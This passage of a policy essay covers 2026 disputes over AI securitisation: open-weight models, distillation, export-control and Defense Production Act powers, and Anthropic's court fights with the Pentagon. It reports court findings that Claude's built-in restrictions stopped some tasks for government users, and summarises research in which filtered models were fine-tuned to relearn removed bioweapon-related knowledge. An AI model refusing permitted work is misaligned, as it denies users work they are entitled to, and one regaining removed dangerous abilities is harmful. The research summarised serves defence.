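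| Fund American open models | A domestic alternative | Possibly another model to misuse |
| Give defenders early access to closed models | More time to fix software | Fewer flaws left to exploit |

Early access for defenders looks like the best of these options for cybersecurity, because it works whoever publishes the next open model. It requires some warning before a release, which governments can sometimes get. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Although they had no power to stop the release, British and American government testers examined the model's hacking abilities between those dates, as UK AISI and CAISI describe in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

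### The distillation dispute

American officials also accuse Chinese developers of stealing abilities from American models by training their own models on the American models' answers. In April, about a week before the House investigation began, the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to MeriTalk. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI made the same accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. The House chairs say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

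Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. Reuters also cited an American official who said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with the Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. The House chairs attribute much of China's apparent progress to it, but they also found that American firms were helping to supply data that trains Chinese models.

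If Chinese developers depend on distillation, the US government could slow open models by restricting who can use American closed models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a developer that keeps up by copying needs the frontier model to be available. Security officials would then have a reason to demand identity checks on paying customers, or to withhold the best models from the public. But if distillation is only one factor among several, such restrictions would cost American companies sales without slowing their Chinese competitors much.

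### The case for open models

Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published an open letter on 24 July supporting open models and warning Washington against over-restricting them (Lichtenberg, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign (Semafor, *Tech leaders back open-source AI*, 2026).

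People who defend computer systems have a strong reason to want open models. A hospital or small bank outside Anthropic's list of trusted partners cannot use Mythos 5, and when it asks Fable 5 for help hacking its own network, a weaker model answers. But it can download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for weaknesses in that network without asking anyone's permission. Fasano and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of GLM-5.3, accept that it can help people secure their own systems.

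The letter also argued that closed models are "not inherently safe", because they can be breached or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The models that attacked outside organisations that July were all closed, which supports this claim. Another danger of concentration became clear in June, when every customer lost access to Fable 5 because of a single export-control letter. A company running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected.

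American businesses already rely on open models for more ordinary reasons. The letter's signatories pointed out that companies can customise the models, run them on their own machines and avoid paying for a proprietary one, according to SiliconANGLE. Even the House chairs acknowledged in their letter to DoorDash that firms may choose Chinese models because they are cheaper and perform competitively (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). American alternatives are weaker. Nvidia's largest open model, released in June, scored 47.7 on a general index of ability, against 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A ban on Chinese models would leave firms to choose between a worse open model and a more expensive closed one.

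Commercial interests shape both sides of this argument. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run. Leicht told ChinaTalk that Anthropic's predictions annoy many people but are not necessarily wrong. He said that because the company also advocates laws to match them, people see only a battle between rival groups and miss the underlying conflict between openness and the control of dangerous technology.

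His reply to the letter begins by conceding that publishing a dangerous tool can work out well in software, because defenders may fix their systems faster than attackers can exploit them. He doubts this holds in biology. A software company can send out a fix in days, whereas protecting a population from a new pathogen takes vaccines, masks and a great deal of time. He also doubts that any national security official will agree to publish a weapon and see who is quicker to use it. He says people who want powerful open models whatever happens should admit that the state as we know it may have to change. He considers that position more honest than assuming governments will tolerate widely available tools for designing bioweapons.

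Leicht thought the letter was cleverly timed. Closed models had caused visible trouble, open models had not yet reached the level of Mythos, and the debate was still about software, where openness has the best record. He doubted the letter would look as good later. Three weeks after it came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI had signed the letter, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned on 17 August about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

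Project Glasswing suggests that defenders benefit most when they get a model first. Its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Z.ai did something like this on a much smaller scale with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime. Two weeks is a short time to fix vulnerable software, but the delay shows that a developer can give some people access to a model before releasing it openly.

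### Removing a dangerous ability before release

Leicht advises supporters of open models to stop telling security officials that openness is safe and to offer them something they can accept. His main example is research into "decoupling dangerous capabilities from general aptitude", so that a developer could publish a capable model that cannot easily relearn the dangerous capabilities. He does not claim this is possible, and elsewhere he says further training can undo limits on particular abilities.

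*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough test of the idea so far. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether a model trained without text about a dangerous subject would be harder to adapt for harmful use than one trained not to discuss it. They trained several language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. They trained one model on all the text and the others on versions with material related to biological weapons removed.

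The filter worked in two stages. First, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was about 8% of the main training set. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

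The researchers tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that experts consider related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four options gave the right answer 46% of the time, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never showed the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

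The researchers then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also failed to give the filtered models the missing knowledge, though it undid one of the leading alternative protections.

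That is a large improvement on a low starting point. The filtered models resisted an attack that took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They are more hopeful that attackers will struggle to find good training material, since the documents and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. A lone extremist might not be able to afford that, though a state easily could.

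When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, however, it used the passage as effectively as an unfiltered model would. This weakness matters because many current systems can search the web and could look up part of what the filter removed. A second technique, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, and it stopped the models from using such passages. But no combination of defences worked when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then gave it the passage.

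### What researchers have added in 2026

Later work, using even smaller models, has mostly strengthened the result. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to avoid throwing out a whole document over a few sentences. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. That is encouraging, because leading open models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

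In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with training that made their model worse at predicting medical writing, their stand-in for a dangerous subject. To restore the lost ability in a model with one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression did some damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

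Models that work directly with genes and proteins may be a harder case. Their developers already rely on filtering training data. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, which have both peaceful and harmful uses.

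Officials would also need tests that could show a filtered model was safe, and Leicht asks for such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluating models under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. A test can show that one attack failed, but an official worried about all the others will see that result as another probabilistic assurance.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

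Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in a small share of documents and that a model could not work out for itself. O'Brien and colleagues think this is why it succeeded with facts about pathogens, when other researchers had failed to make models reliably safer by filtering out toxic language. Much of hacking instead depends on reading code closely and noticing what the programmer overlooked, which is also how a model fixes ordinary bugs. A developer could therefore delete every document about cyberattacks and still produce a model that can find vulnerabilities. Filtered models can also still use material they are given, and a model looking for vulnerabilities would be given the target's code.

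GLM-5.3 illustrates the problem. Z.ai advertised it as "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities", KrASIA reported, which suggests that the two sets of skills grew together. According to eWeek, Z.ai built it on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and attributes all the improvement to later training, in which the model was rewarded for succeeding at artificial tasks. Filtering the base model's training text would not have prevented gains made at that later stage. Somebody with enough computing power could also train a filtered open model in the same way. A developer could avoid the danger by making its model worse at programming, but programming is one of the main reasons companies want these models.

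Filtering is therefore more promising for biology, where Leicht finds the case for open release weakest, than for hacking, where he finds it strongest. An American developer could remove research on dangerous pathogens from its training data and still argue that defenders need a model good at finding software flaws. If Congress funds the open-model initiative that the House chairs want, it could require this filtering as a condition. Congress could not impose the same condition on Z.ai or Moonshot, and an attacker needs only one capable, unfiltered model.

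## How far could a president go under existing law?

Leicht tells readers to consult the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and the Defense Production Act. Each gives officials real power over an AI company, but none clearly lets them run one. The best evidence of what courts will allow comes from procurement laws that he doesn't mention, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic in March.

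### The Export Administration Regulations

The Commerce Department administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters normally check public lists to see whether an item needs a licence for a given destination. Officials can bypass the lists by sending an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

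The letter that Anthropic received on 12 June went much further, because it covered every foreigner in the world. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that worry. But the regulation concerns particular countries, so it is hard to see how it justified cutting off ordinary users in Canada.

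The other ground is the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The section has no geographical limit, but the Act ties these controls to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several departments and a period for public comment. The department sent its letter without consulting other agencies, so a company could reasonably question whether that process took place.

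A company has few ways to raise such questions in court. Congress exempted these export controls from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an unreasonable agency decision. Companies can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on the second ground. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, which probably left the court with nothing to block.

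### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Under the EAR, an export can take place inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a Canadian engineer in Ohio, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States. The June letter applied the same idea to the use of a model.

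Suppose an American insurer has built Fable 5 into the software its clerks use. Anthropic can see that a request came from the insurer's account, but not whether the clerk who typed it is a citizen. Some requests come from automated agents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to work out which foreign nationals could reach the models directly or indirectly, including through internal tools and other companies' platforms. Few businesses could have done that on a Friday evening, and civil penalties can apply even to accidental export violations. Anthropic could therefore comply immediately only by turning the models off for everyone.

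An order limited to users in named countries would have been easier to follow, because a company can estimate a user's location from a request, but not their citizenship. The government's use of its power over exports therefore caused a domestic shutdown, perhaps unintentionally.

### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers have good reasons to doubt that the EAR reach this far. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers, not the model itself. Mayer Brown points out that three Commerce Department advisory opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, did not treat remote use of software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. Companies across the industry had relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the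 bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

It is also unclear what kind of item a model is. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, controlled model weights, while the June letter controlled the models themselves. Under the 2018 Act, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter identified no such item.

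The government's best reply would be that some of a model's answers are themselves dangerous exports. If Fable 5 writes a working attack program for a customer in Moscow, that program has been exported. Mayer Brown considers this narrow reading possible, but it would justify controlling only certain answers, which most users never request. The firm suggests that the department could instead publish a technical threshold for the models that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered.

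### The munitions list

ITAR applies to items on the United States Munitions List, which the State Department maintains under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The list has 21 categories, including firearms, warships and spacecraft. To add an AI model, the State Department would need the Defense Department's agreement and would have to show that the model meets the list's criteria, for example that it provides a critical military or intelligence advantage. The last category is a catch-all for items that officials want to control before they have amended the rest of the list.

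If a model were put on the munitions list, its developer would have to register with the State Department even if it exported nothing. It would need approval to share the model or technical data about it with foreigners, including its own foreign employees, and sometimes even to help a foreign customer use it. US policy is to refuse such approval for China. Congress has barred courts from reviewing a decision to put an item on the list, although constitutional challenges remain possible, as the encryption cases of the 1990s showed.

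A model built for military hacking would fit the list fairly naturally, but Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the general public, would fit it badly. Officials may also see little reason to try listing it, since an is-informed letter took it off the market within hours. ITAR restricts access by foreigners, so it would not directly let the State Department choose which Americans could use a model.

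### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only one of the three laws that lets the government make a company work for it. Its first power, over priorities, lets a president require a company to accept a government order and fulfil it before its other business, if he considers this necessary or appropriate for national defence. Congress has defined national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. A president could therefore make a cloud company give a government project first use of its chips, and the Act would protect the company from lawsuits by the customers who had to wait.

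The second power is to allocate materials, services and facilities. For AI, the obvious target is computing power. But before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, a president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in a less disruptive way. Chips might meet that test during a shortage. A finished model is harder to call scarce, because serving one customer does not use it up.

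The third power lets officials require reports and records, and issue subpoenas, to find out what an industry can supply. President Biden relied on it in October 2023 when he ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before any court had decided whether the power covered it.

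None of this requires a hearing. The president delegates the powers to departments, which issue the orders. A company normally has two or three weeks to accept or reject an order. Wilfully disobeying a priority order can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. But most of the Act is temporary, so a president can use those parts only while Congress keeps renewing them.

On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic to get Claude without the contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found in her 27 August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the restrictions for military users existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Hegseth could therefore have ordered the existing model on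 new terms without any change to the software. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise.

Hegseth would have had a weaker case for ordering Anthropic to train a new model without its usual refusals, because a supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic would argue that an unrestricted Claude is a new product, while the government would argue that it is the existing one with a fault removed. Hegseth never carried out this threat, so no court has had to decide the question.

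### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

He carried out a different threat. The dispute began with a 2024 contract in which the Biden administration let Anthropic restrict what the military could do with Claude. Dean Ball said on the podcast EconTalk (Hoover Institution, 2026) that the Trump administration expanded the contract in the summer of 2025 and kept both restrictions. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two.

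Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it feared that the law had not kept up with AI. Ball, who shares that fear, gave phone location data as an example. Weather apps collect it, companies sell it, and an agency can legally buy it. Until recently, agencies had too few analysts to study more than a small number of people this way, but AI removes that limit. Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the Pentagon's position that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

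At their meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. These threats were hard to reconcile, as Lin later noted, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

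The formal designation was narrower. It kept Anthropic out of the Pentagon's own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but contractors such as Microsoft could still use Claude for everything else. Anthropic received it on 4 March as two letters under two different statutes, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

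Each statute sends disputes to a different court, which is why Anthropic had to sue twice.

### The California ruling

While the case continued, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the first statute, section 3252, on 26 March. In August she ruled almost entirely for Anthropic.

She concluded that officials had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. Her main evidence was their own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had complained about its behaviour in the press in his memo justifying the designation. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions and praised its work for two years, and there was no record of a supply-chain risk until the argument became public.

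Lin also found that the designation did not meet the statute's definition, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read the definition as aimed at covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military installed it, the government argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

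Officials had broken procedural rules too. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. The record contained no evidence that anyone had seriously considered a milder measure. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

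Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked authority to tell agencies what to buy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had supported the government in the other case.

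### The appeals court's ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington heard that case. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026).

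The second statute, section 4713, comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt or deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In his view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks.

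The two courts also described the same events very differently. Katsas wrote that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. Lin considered one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Katsas thought the question left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that Anthropic took no action, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection.

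Lin's account gives little reason to expect sabotage, but under Katsas's reading the government did not have to expect any. He also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. He found that officials had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation, and that although Anthropic had no warning, it had been able to contest the decision afterwards. He said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute, so the first designation remains void while the second stands.

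Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that because "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", it should mean something deliberate and deceptive. Otherwise, she warned, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also argues that the majority misread Congress, relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements described different threats. CCIA, the technology companies' trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

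They have reason to worry, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Ball said OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon relies on technical safeguards, so a model might detect mass surveillance and refuse to help. By Katsas's reasoning, a model that can refuse a user's request might present a supply-chain risk even if the contract allows every lawful use. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority did not require him to consider alternatives for each use.

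On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported. The court had not decided by 20 November, and apparently still had not in early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if the court rehears the case, the designation will stay in force unless the judges suspend it.

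The courts have given Anthropic some protection, but slowly. Hegseth went from threat to designation in a week, but the appeals court took nearly seven months to rule on the designation. A designation can also do more damage than its legal terms require. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, according to the Northern District of California. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping the company's products entirely, as reported in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

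### What these laws do not clearly permit

| What officials might want | Likeliest legal basis | How firm it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop foreigners from using a model | Is-informed letter | Worked in June, but doubtful for remote access |
| Put government work first | Defense Production Act | Firm for services a company already sells |
| Learn how a company trains and tests models | Defense Production Act | Used by Biden, untested in court |
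| Exclude a company from defence contracts | Supply-chain statutes | Upheld under one, rejected under the other |
| Make a company remove trained-in refusals | Defense Production Act | Doubtful |
| Choose which Americans may use a model | None directly | Weak, though an export letter can have this effect |
| Direct a company's research | None directly | Weak |
| Take ownership | None of these laws | Needs Congress or the owners' consent |

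Officials could pay a company for research, and might use a priority order if the company already sold research as a service. They would struggle to redirect a laboratory that wanted to work on something else. The priorities power expressly excludes employment contracts, so a president could not use it to assign engineers to a military project.

The main precedent on ownership is from 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. He had seized them to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The original Defense Production Act let presidents requisition some property, but that power lapsed in 1953. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It applies to articles and materials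 that Congress has authorised exclusively for military use, so it would not easily cover a commercial model. It also provides for possession with compensation rather than ownership.

A president who wanted a share of an AI company would do better to negotiate for one. In August 2025 the chipmaker Intel agreed to give the Trump administration about a tenth of the company in return for federal money, most of which the government had already promised it. An AI company might agree to a similar deal if it feared another export letter, and a court would then have much less to review.

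## Is government control inevitable, and would it last?

Existing law gives a president several ways to hurt an AI company but no clear way to run one, so a full lockdown would need new laws or the companies' cooperation. Leicht expects the government to take control anyway, and he thinks that control could become permanent. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, Congress gave the government a monopoly over nuclear power in 1946 but ended it eight years later.

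### Why Leicht thinks nobody can stop it

Leicht starts with officials' incentives. He says they want companies to ask "for permission rather than forgiveness", and he expects them to drop their attachment to liberty and economic openness once the danger is visible enough. Officials are also more likely to be blamed for allowing a harmful model than for delaying a useful one, which supports his argument. If somebody uses a model to black out a city, the officials who allowed its release will be blamed, but few voters will ever hear about a drug that a delayed model would have helped to discover.

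But officials can also get blamed for falling behind China or for a stock market crash, and in 2026 they often gave those worries more weight. When OpenAI's agents reached government websites in September, the White House responded with a voluntary accord.

Leicht's argument also relies on the companies' need for the government's goodwill, but he calls the relationship "co-dependent", and the government has a lot to lose too. If it kept refusing releases, it would frighten the investors who pay for the next model. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), Leicht said that nobody would pass a policy that crashed the stock market while they were in office. He was explaining why an indefinite pause on AI development won't happen, but the same reasoning rules out any lockdown harsh enough to scare investors away.

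He also made the events of 2026 sound much less inevitable in that interview than in his essay. He said Bessent got involved because some banks happened to take their fears to the Treasury, and that nobody knows which official it will be next time. He attributed the administration's overreaction to its failure to build up any expertise beforehand, which left it with no mild option when Mythos appeared. If that is right, a better prepared government would react less strongly. Leicht could reply that chance decides only who acts and when, and that the underlying pressure guarantees somebody will act. That would defend a forecast that officials will keep intervening, but it wouldn't show that their interventions will lead to a lockdown.

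Leicht gives no date for his prediction and names no event that would prove it wrong. If he means only that officials will have a say before the strongest models launch, that was already true when he wrote. There is much less evidence for the broader claim that the government will decide who may develop, release and use frontier models.

### Is Anthropic a willing partner?

Leicht doubts that Anthropic, the company best placed to resist government control, wants to resist it very much. He repeats a rumour that its founders always meant it to become part of the American security state.

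The best evidence on this is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on 10 June, the day after Fable 5 came out and two days before the Commerce Department's letter. Amodei (2026) argues that frontier models, like airliners, should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail. In 2023 and 2024 he feared that rules written too early would miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that only made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. He now says that Mythos Preview and the risks it revealed justify going further.

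Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. If anything, Leicht understates his case, because Anthropic was asking for a stronger government power than officials were then seeking.

But Amodei wants a different kind of power from the one Leicht fears. It would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A qualified third party would assess each model, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Anthropic's summary of its own proposals, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds fines tied to global revenue. Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, a civilian regulator, so it would not be securitisation in Leicht's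 sense.

Amodei also writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying bulk personal data for mass surveillance. Anthropic had already sued the Pentagon twice in a dispute over similar limits. If Anthropic simply wanted to join the security state, it would have signed the Pentagon's contract.

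One passage from Amodei does support Leicht. He thinks the most powerful systems may soon be less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that somebody could turn into a weapon, and that the government may then need more aggressive measures, which he doesn't specify. If that happens, Anthropic may object only to the terms of government control and no longer to the principle.

Some critics see plain self-interest. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* calls a system of compulsory audits "a moat, dressed in safety language". Anthropic's proposed thresholds partly address this charge, because the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a serious challenger would face the full cost of compliance just as it was catching up.

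### What changed after March 2025

Leicht wrote *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in response to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), published a week earlier. Hendrycks is a prominent AI safety advocate, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which had just won a large defence contract. They proposed that the great powers deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Leicht objected that they assumed national security officials would be in charge.

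Some of his reasons for doubting this have weakened more than others. His view that current models had little military value no longer held after Mythos, which agencies across the government wanted to use. The technology investors in Trump's coalition still oppose control, but cabinet members now overrule them on some points. The commercial reasons still hold. AI companies rely on private investors, who might stop investing if a government takeover made their returns uncertain, and competition between the companies drives progress.

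Leicht also changed his account of history. In 2025 he pointed out that phones, computers and the internet had become strategically vital and had mostly stayed in private hands. In *Locked Down*, he reduces the failures of state control to a "few occasions". His earlier list was better. The events of 2026 justify raising the estimated chance of lockdown, but not treating it as certain.

They also let us check his old warning that such forecasts help bring about what they predict. He had listed who gains from making them. Leading developers could become defence contractors that newcomers would find hard to displace. Companies selling AI to the military could attract investors. Safety advocates could win over Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product. Everyone else would then adjust their proposals to fit the expected trend. "Quick, rename the safety institute!" he joked. Britain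 had renamed its own the AI Security Institute a month earlier.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells study securitisation as a way of talking, so in their view a forecast like this could be part of it. Leicht thinks securitisation matters only if it changes who decides. In *Locking Down Autonomy*, Robb (2026) blames the heads of AI companies, saying their years of self-serving warnings prompted the government to act. The warnings may have made officials readier to believe the worst, but officials had heard them for years without doing much, and they acted within months of seeing what Mythos could do.

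Forecasts of government control may have more influence from now on, because a company that thinks control is coming anyway has little reason to refuse a request. In 2025 Leicht regretted that people working on policy were drifting from asking whether to securitise AI to asking how best to do it. *Locked Down* is an example of that drift, though it didn't need to be, because most of his recommendations don't depend on assuming that control is inevitable. Civilian oversight and good outside testers would be worth having even if the chance of lockdown were only one in four.

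### The people he is arguing with

*Locked Down* seems to have drawn no published reply by early December, but Leicht's opponents had set out their positions before he wrote.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, argued for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He said that licensing and surveillance strict enough to stop powerful models from spreading would leave those models with governments and a few large companies, and that this would be more dangerous than letting everyone have them. Robb agrees about who benefits, but like Leicht he calls the shift to restricted access inevitable. He thinks its real purpose is to keep the gains from AI for existing elites.

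Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast among the security hawks. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that some form of government project to build superhuman AI would be under way by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could keep such a technology safe from Chinese spies. In a podcast interview that month, quoted in *Control Plane*, he described it as "a joint venture between cloud providers, labs, and the government", with intelligence agencies at least running the security. The government became much more involved in 2026, as he expected, but Anthropic and OpenAI are still rivals with separate owners, and neither has joined such a venture.

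Leicht stands between these camps, as does *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. The paper treats the June order and export letter as the clearest signs yet of securitisation, and raises the concern that decisions about who gets access are quietly moving out of open political debate.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, argues instead that AI is shifting economic and political power from governments to companies. Of the dozens of significant models that Stanford tracked in 2022, all but three came from industry, and government lawyers have struggled against better-resourced corporate ones. The essay appeared in January, five months before a single letter took Fable 5 off the market. The letter showed that the government can still stop a product, though it lacks the engineers it would need to build one.

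### How control could become permanent

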